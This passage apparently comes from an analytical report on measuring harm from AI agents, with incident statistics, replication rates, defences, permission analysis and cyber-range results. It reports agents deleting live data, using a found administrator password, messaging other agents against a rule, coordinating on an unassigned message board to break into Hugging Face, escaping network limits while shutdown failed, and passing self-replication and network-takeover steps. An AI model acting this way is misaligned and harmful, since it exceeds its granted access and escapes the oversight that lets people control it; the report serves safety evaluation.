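A positive $\tau_M$ also doesn't identify a single cause. The Replit deletion required tests that reached the live database, an agent that could run them, and an account with permission to recreate tables. Removing any one of the three would have prevented this deletion, so all three would get the same estimate.

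### Harm without an attacker

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They verified 244 of them against their most detailed sources, correcting 76 records in the process. In 199 of the verified incidents, an action the agent chose caused the harm, and the incident could be rebuilt without training a model. Of these, 72 are harms that occurred in the wild, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 38 come from vendors' evaluations and threat reports.

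| | Harm in the wild | Demonstrated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |
| Another kind of attack | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 72 | 89 |

Of the 72 harms in the wild, 23 came from acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or account, and 21 from unchecked authority. In those 21 cases, the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes such failures as a problem of authorisation rather than capability. In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory, and the agent also deletes an old settings file that held the only copy of the production passwords.

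The table is strong evidence that researchers' demonstrations do not resemble the harms that become public. But it doesn't show that 86% of all harm from agents happens without an attacker, because quiet thefts rarely become public. The catalogue also excludes incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, so it largely omits misuse. In the Agent Incident Registry, which has different rules, 42% of realised harms from generative agents involved no attacker.

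### What five models repeated

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each model three times in every condition. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. The table shows the rates with the hazard for the main groups, which overlap, and gives the number of replications in brackets.

| Model | No attacker (48) | Any attacker (60) | Untrusted instructions (43) | Malicious or altered components (13) | Unchecked authority (19) | All (108) |
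|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% | 32% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% | 43% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% | 44% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% | 43% | 33% |

Unchecked authority led to harm in 29% to 44% of runs, compared with 0% to 28% for untrusted instructions, the category that covers prompt injection. Wang and colleagues stress that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though the gap for DeepSeek is one percentage point. Incidents without an attacker caused more harm than all types of attack combined for only two models, because malicious skills and tool servers succeeded so often.

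Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain only 2%. All five models did harm in 18 replications, and none of them did in 51 others. But the choice of model mattered a lot for prompt injection, which Sonnet 4.6 resisted in all 138 runs.

In most cases the agents do not seem to have recognised the danger. In 164 harmful runs by Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's text never identified the hazard before the harmful step, although a tool had already shown evidence of it in 64 of those runs. But agents do sometimes knowingly act against instructions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the independent AI evaluator METR, includes 44 such cases.

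Newer models may do less harm. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of runs, while the five older models ranged from 15% to 35%. The comparison leaves out the other 45 replications, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

### What the 89% counts

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications, which is the paper's best-known figure. The harm counts as reproduced if at least one run with the hazard ends in harm, and the 89% includes results from older models and revised simulations.

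| Standard | Replications | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm significantly more common with the hazard, five current models | 32 | 30% |
| At least one harmful run by those models | 57 | 53% |
| Also counting older or weaker models | 80 | 74% |
| Also counting revised simulations | 96 | 89% |

A threshold of one harmful run is easy to meet when five models have three attempts each. If each run had a 5% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful run in 15 would be about 54%.

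The 23 replications added in the third row came from models such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. The other 16 needed changes to the simulation. The researchers could give the agent more turns, restore a documented detail of the product or remove something the report did not mention, and they made the same change in the control. These revisions are reasonable, but the researchers made them after seeing the original version fail. The 89% is therefore good evidence that most of the reported harms are possible in some agent, but it is weak evidence about the agents a firm would deploy today.

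No model reproduced EchoLeak. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the planted request as an attack and refused it. In 33 runs, GPT-5.6-luna never repeated the inbox deletion that Summer Yue reported.

### A message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. The system accessed some internal datasets and several credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later identified the main model as an internal research prototype.

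The agents were in OpenAI's own security evaluations. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of METR's investigation, some agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and discovered agents in other sandboxes. One of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

ROGUE-AI rebuilt only the start of this, when agents begin to coordinate on a channel nobody assigned to them. It put 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they could not finish, because their decryption keys had gone to other agents. One line in a configuration file listed a message board. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for one, the first after 62 seconds. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted.

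The board kept running in the control, so the experiment changed what the agents knew about, not which services existed. The result is evidence that advertising a shared service can start coordination. However, all 35 agents could read one another's posts, so the results from the 11 agents are not independent. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway, but that run also included a sentence about scoring that does not appear in the incident reports.

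No agent that held someone else's key opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another. The simulation also left out the escape from the sandbox, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems. It therefore gives no estimate of how likely such agents are to attack another company.

### Narrower authority and separate credentials

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some of these, they wrote an adaptive variant designed to cause the same harm despite the defence. The table pools results from the five models.

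| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks, including scoped credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Tool-layer checks are the closest to permissions, but they include both scoped credentials and lists of allowed and forbidden actions, so the 4% cannot be attributed to separating credentials alone. Many of the failures under adaptive variants came from checks that matched only the form of an action. For example, one check blocked the web paths that a site had asked automated visitors to avoid. When the researchers moved the data to an unlisted path, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs.

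One rebuilt incident involved a tool that turned malicious after its user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to the tool's exact description and lapsed if that description changed.

Confirmation would probably work less well in an office than the simulated user's perfect record suggests. That user approved only actions the task required, whereas most of the paid testers in Anthropic's August study let a dangerous command through.

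Warnings can also reduce harm while permissions stay fixed. On replications that the models had repeatedly failed, Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 runs when a warning after each tool output stated the hazard and its consequence. The other four models still did harm in up to 62% of runs with the warning. With a neutral note of the same length, each of the five models did harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

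### How far the rates generalise

ROGUE-AI measures the probability of harm per encounter in the expected-harm formula but does not measure exposure, so its 18% to 33% range does not estimate how often agents cause harm at work. Every incident entered the catalogue because something had gone wrong or a test had shown that it could, and the selection rule favoured cases with detailed evidence. The rebuilds then placed the hazard where an agent would encounter it in an ordinary attempt at the task.

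AI agents wrote the simulations, which adds another uncertainty. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original simulations. The harm rates were almost equal, at 11 of 30 runs for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old, but only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result, reproduced or not, in both versions. Averages over many replications are therefore more trustworthy than any single result. In seven of the replications that reproduced the incident, the control also differed from the incident in more than the hazard.

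Three runs per model are too few to reliably estimate the rate of harmful runs, since zero in three is compatible with a true rate of up to 63%. The researchers repeated 15 of the rebuilds with GPT-5.6-luna. In one, which involved unapproved wiki edits, the result went from 1 harmful run in 3 to 12 in 30. None of the 15 changed from no harm to some harm or the reverse.

### Removing one permission

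To measure a permission, a tester would keep the hazard in every run and change the agent's authority. For a permission $i$, the effect is

$$\delta_i = R_M(\text{hazard present, } i \text{ granted}) - R_M(\text{hazard present, } i \text{ withheld})$$

with the task, model and harness fixed. In the Replit rebuild, the tests would always share the live database, and the tester would switch the agent's right to drop tables there.

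*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports a similar comparison on several database systems. The agents used either the account from the database's quickstart guide, often an administrator's, or a narrower account that on most systems could not drop or empty whole tables. On PostgreSQL, permanent loss of protected rows fell from 13.7% of runs to 5.1% with the narrower account. Almost all of the improvement came from protecting a backup copy, and the agents lost original records in 21 of 432 runs with each account.

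The narrower account still allowed agents to delete rows. In a task about freeing disk space, they deleted rows from the same table after a refusal in 6 of 36 paired runs. On Valkey, where the narrower account blocked the commands behind nearly all the losses, the loss of original records fell from 11.1% to zero. The models were small and open, so the rates may not apply to commercial agents, but the experiment shows why a tester has to check for other actions that could cause the same harm before attributing an effect to a permission.

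A leftover password can be such a substitute. In 106 runs with the narrower accounts, the agent came across an administrator's password stored in a table. It used the password in 24 of those runs, mostly to make a change the task had asked for.

### Removing two permissions

Suppose the tester can independently grant or withhold the right to drop tables and the right to delete rows. The harm is the loss of live records. The rates are invented.

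| | Can delete rows | Cannot delete rows |
|---|---|---|
| **Can drop tables** | 20% | 18% |
| **Cannot drop tables** | 15% | 0% |

Removing only the right to drop tables lowers the harm rate from 20% to 15%, and removing only the right to delete rows lowers it to 18%. Removing both lowers it to 0%. The interaction contrast is 20 − 15 − 18 + 0 = −13 points, because either permission can largely replace the other.

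A different pair could give the opposite result. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes developers whose coding agents ran without approvals in environments that held production credentials. Two agents dropped production tables, but this did no harm because they were scratch tables that the developers meant to rebuild. The paper identifies four conditions that made the setup dangerous: autonomous execution, access to production, authority to destroy data, and no independent check before the action took effect. If a loss requires both access to production and authority to destroy data, removing either one prevents it. A 20% harm rate with both present would then give a contrast of +20 points.

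As with the office assistant's five grants, the scored harm should be one that every configuration can cause, such as lost or incorrect records on the live site. It should count regardless of who runs the final command, because an agent without production access might still give its user a destructive command to run. Each configuration also needs a version without the hazard and a record of how many tasks the agent completed.

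By the earlier formula, detecting the 13-point contrast would take about 200 runs in each of the four configurations, or 800 in total. Running Sonnet 4.6 through all the replications took more than 1,000 runs and cost about $47, so 800 runs might cost around $30. Since most of the variation in ROGUE-AI's results lies between replications, a tester would learn more from dividing the 800 runs among 40 incidents, with five runs per configuration, than from using them all on the Replit rebuild.

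## How access changes the size of the worst outcome

A test of database permissions might count a run as harmful if the agent loses any live record, even though losing the whole table would harm the firm far more than losing one row. A permission can also raise the largest possible loss, as email access did when agents used it to raise their own spending cap.

### What limits the loss from each grant

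Different things limit the cost of a failure for each of the office assistant's grants.

| What the assistant can do | What limits the loss | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make payments | A cumulative cap, or else the account balance | The agent gets the cap raised |
| Delete files | Backups | The agent can delete the backups too |
| Read and send email | What the mailbox contains | A leaked password opens other accounts |
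| Run code with network access or stored credentials | The systems those connections and credentials open | One system holds credentials for the next |

Payment has the simplest limit, a cumulative cap, but the cap covers only direct losses. If the assistant fails to pay a 15-euro renewal fee and the firm's website goes offline for a week, the cap does not limit the lost business.

If the firm makes working backups every night and stores them where the assistant can't reach them, each of the thirty staff loses about a day's work in the worst deletion, plus the time it takes to restore the files. The Cursor agent described earlier could do more damage because its access token also let it delete the backups. Backups don't reduce the harm from leaked data, since the firm can't take back a file that a stranger has already copied.

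Harm from network access and stored credentials is the hardest to put a limit on. A 2024 advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes a human red team that took over one section of an organisation's network but could not move into the Windows section because it had no credentials for it. The team got into the Windows section separately, through phishing, and found unsecured administrator credentials there. With these it took control of the whole Windows domain, then broke into an outside organisation that had a trust relationship with the first. The two break-ins differed in other ways too, but the credentials clearly had a large effect on how far each one spread.

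The worst-case loss for a set of grants $G$ can be written as

$$S_{\max}(G) = \sum_{j \in \text{reach}(G)} v_j$$

where $\text{reach}(G)$ is every system the agent could get into, directly or with what it finds along the way, and $v_j$ is the largest possible loss from system $j$. As an invented example, suppose the largest loss is 20,000 euros on the assistant's own machine, 150,000 in the accounting system, and 2 million at a payroll company that serves many firms. If the assistant can run code on a machine with no stored credentials, the worst case is 20,000 euros. If that machine holds a password for the accounting system, which in turn holds one for the payroll company, the worst case is 2.17 million. A permission list would read "code execution" in both cases.

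### Why an average can miss the largest loss

Two invented assistants have the same expected loss, which here is simply probability times severity:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in any month | 5% | 0.001% |
| Size of the loss | 200 euros | 1,000,000 euros |
| Expected monthly loss | 10 euros | 10 euros |

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 months of work with each. Assistant A will have about 50 losses, and its measured average will be close to 10 euros. Assistant B has a 99% chance of no losses, which gives a measured average of zero. In the remaining 1% of tests, the average will be at least 1,000 euros. The tester will therefore never get a figure near the true 10 euros for assistant B. A result of no losses in 1,000 months is compatible with a monthly loss probability of up to about 0.3%, which would mean an expected loss of 3,000 euros a month.

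Even a perfectly measured average loss doesn't show how likely a small firm is to go bankrupt. For a firm with 50,000 euros in reserve, assistant A is a minor expense, while assistant B has a small chance of bankrupting it. The firm should ask for the probability of a loss above 50,000 euros as well as the expected loss. The vendor, by contrast, should expect about one firm to suffer the million-euro loss each year if 10,000 firms use assistant B.

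### Skill and affordances

The likelihood of the worst outcome depends partly on what the model knows how to do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2023) separates a model's abilities from its affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. The paper distinguishes what a system could do with any conceivable affordances, what it can do with its current ones, and what it could do after using those to acquire more.

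A granted capability is an affordance the deployer provides on purpose. Other affordances are accidental, such as an administrator's password left in a database table.

Developers' risk ratings mostly concern skill. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualifies as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Skill can rise quickly while access stays the same. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm that replaces Sol with Astra may therefore increase its worst-case risk without changing any permissions.

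### Outcomes that take several stages

Severe outcomes usually require an agent to complete several stages in turn, and researchers can test each stage separately. An early example is *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It examined whether an agent could copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control. The researchers split this into obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing them on new machines, and continuing to run there.

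The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts. The researchers concluded that no model posed a credible threat of replicating itself at the time. One remaining obstacle was passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. A deployer who gives an agent a funded cloud account removes that obstacle, regardless of the model's skill.

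If a harm needs $n$ stages and each stage $j$ succeeds independently with probability $p_j$, the chance of completing all of them is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

If each of five stages has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. Raising the success rate at each stage by a factor of 1.8 therefore makes the full outcome about 19 times as likely.

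A grant that makes stage $i$ certain adds

$$(1-p_i)\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

to that chance. The table shows the chance of completing all five stages, depending on how well the model does at the other four.

| Success at each of the other four stages | Model can't do the fifth | Model does the fifth equally well | Grant supplies the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| 90% | 0% | 59% | 66% |
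| 99% | 0% | 95% | 96% |

If the model cannot complete the fifth stage alone, the grant adds 6 percentage points with the weakest model and 96 with the strongest. The same permission therefore becomes far more dangerous as the model gets better at the other stages. But if the strongest model could already complete the fifth stage 99% of the time, the grant adds only 1 point.

Real stages are rarely independent. Suppose half of all networks are so weak that every stage succeeds and the other half are so strong that every stage fails. Each stage then has an average success rate of 50%, but the chance of completing all five is also 50%, not the 3% you get by multiplying the five rates. Agents can also retry a failed step or find a way around it. Multiplying success rates measured separately is therefore a poor substitute for testing the whole sequence.

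The AI Security Institute has since run such tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the early version would succeed at 96.3% of individual steps and the later one at 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the completion rate. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the versions could also be chance.

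### The December 2026 cyber range

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from a harder range with stronger defences and no planted way in. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

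GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 78%. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute disabled OpenAI's safeguards limiting help with hacking. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so they effectively started with an attacker's foothold. They still had no login credentials or internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack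 a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The most useful way to measure the effect of permissions would be to compare the same model with and without the extra access, but the institute does not appear to have done this. Its runs compared three models, so they show that skill had a large effect but not how much the starting position contributed.

The results fit two possibilities: GPT-6.2 Astra might have broken in from outside just as reliably, in which case the mistake added nothing, or it might have failed every time without the extra access. In the second case, if GPT-5.6 Sol would also have failed from outside, as seems likely, the interaction contrast between skill and access would be 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100 percentage points. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to test one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold, which should help settle this.

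The range also measured a step towards severe harm, not how large that harm would be. An intruder with administrative control could copy research, destroy it or do nothing, but the test ended before that point. Thesis9 notes that the test provides no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. The institute still regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do, and Zorz notes that better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance could improve those results.

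### Internet access that nobody granted

On 20 September 2026, a few weeks before those tests, an OpenAI agent was working on a search task during training, using an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

An offline copy limits how much harm an agent can do, because nothing it does to the copy affects anyone else. A live connection removes that limit, even if the agent uses it only to consult a chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

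Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI now bars internet access while training its frontier models. That removes a permission, but the agent in September was not supposed to have live access either, so the change helps only as far as OpenAI enforces it.

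Similar mistakes have had worse consequences. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents compromised four services in all during the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, says Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. Unintended internet access led to a chatbot query in one case and break-ins in the other two, but the models' tasks and skills also differed, so the three cases cannot show how much damage a connection will do on average.

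The September incident also shows that severity depends on how long it takes to stop an agent. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Suppose the office assistant made a bad 200-euro payment every minute, with no cumulative limit. The firm would lose 3,000 euros if it stopped the assistant after 15 minutes, but 33,000 euros if the shutdown took as long as OpenAI's, provided the account held that much. A cumulative limit of 1,000 euros, enforced by the bank, would stop the payments after five minutes even if nobody noticed them.
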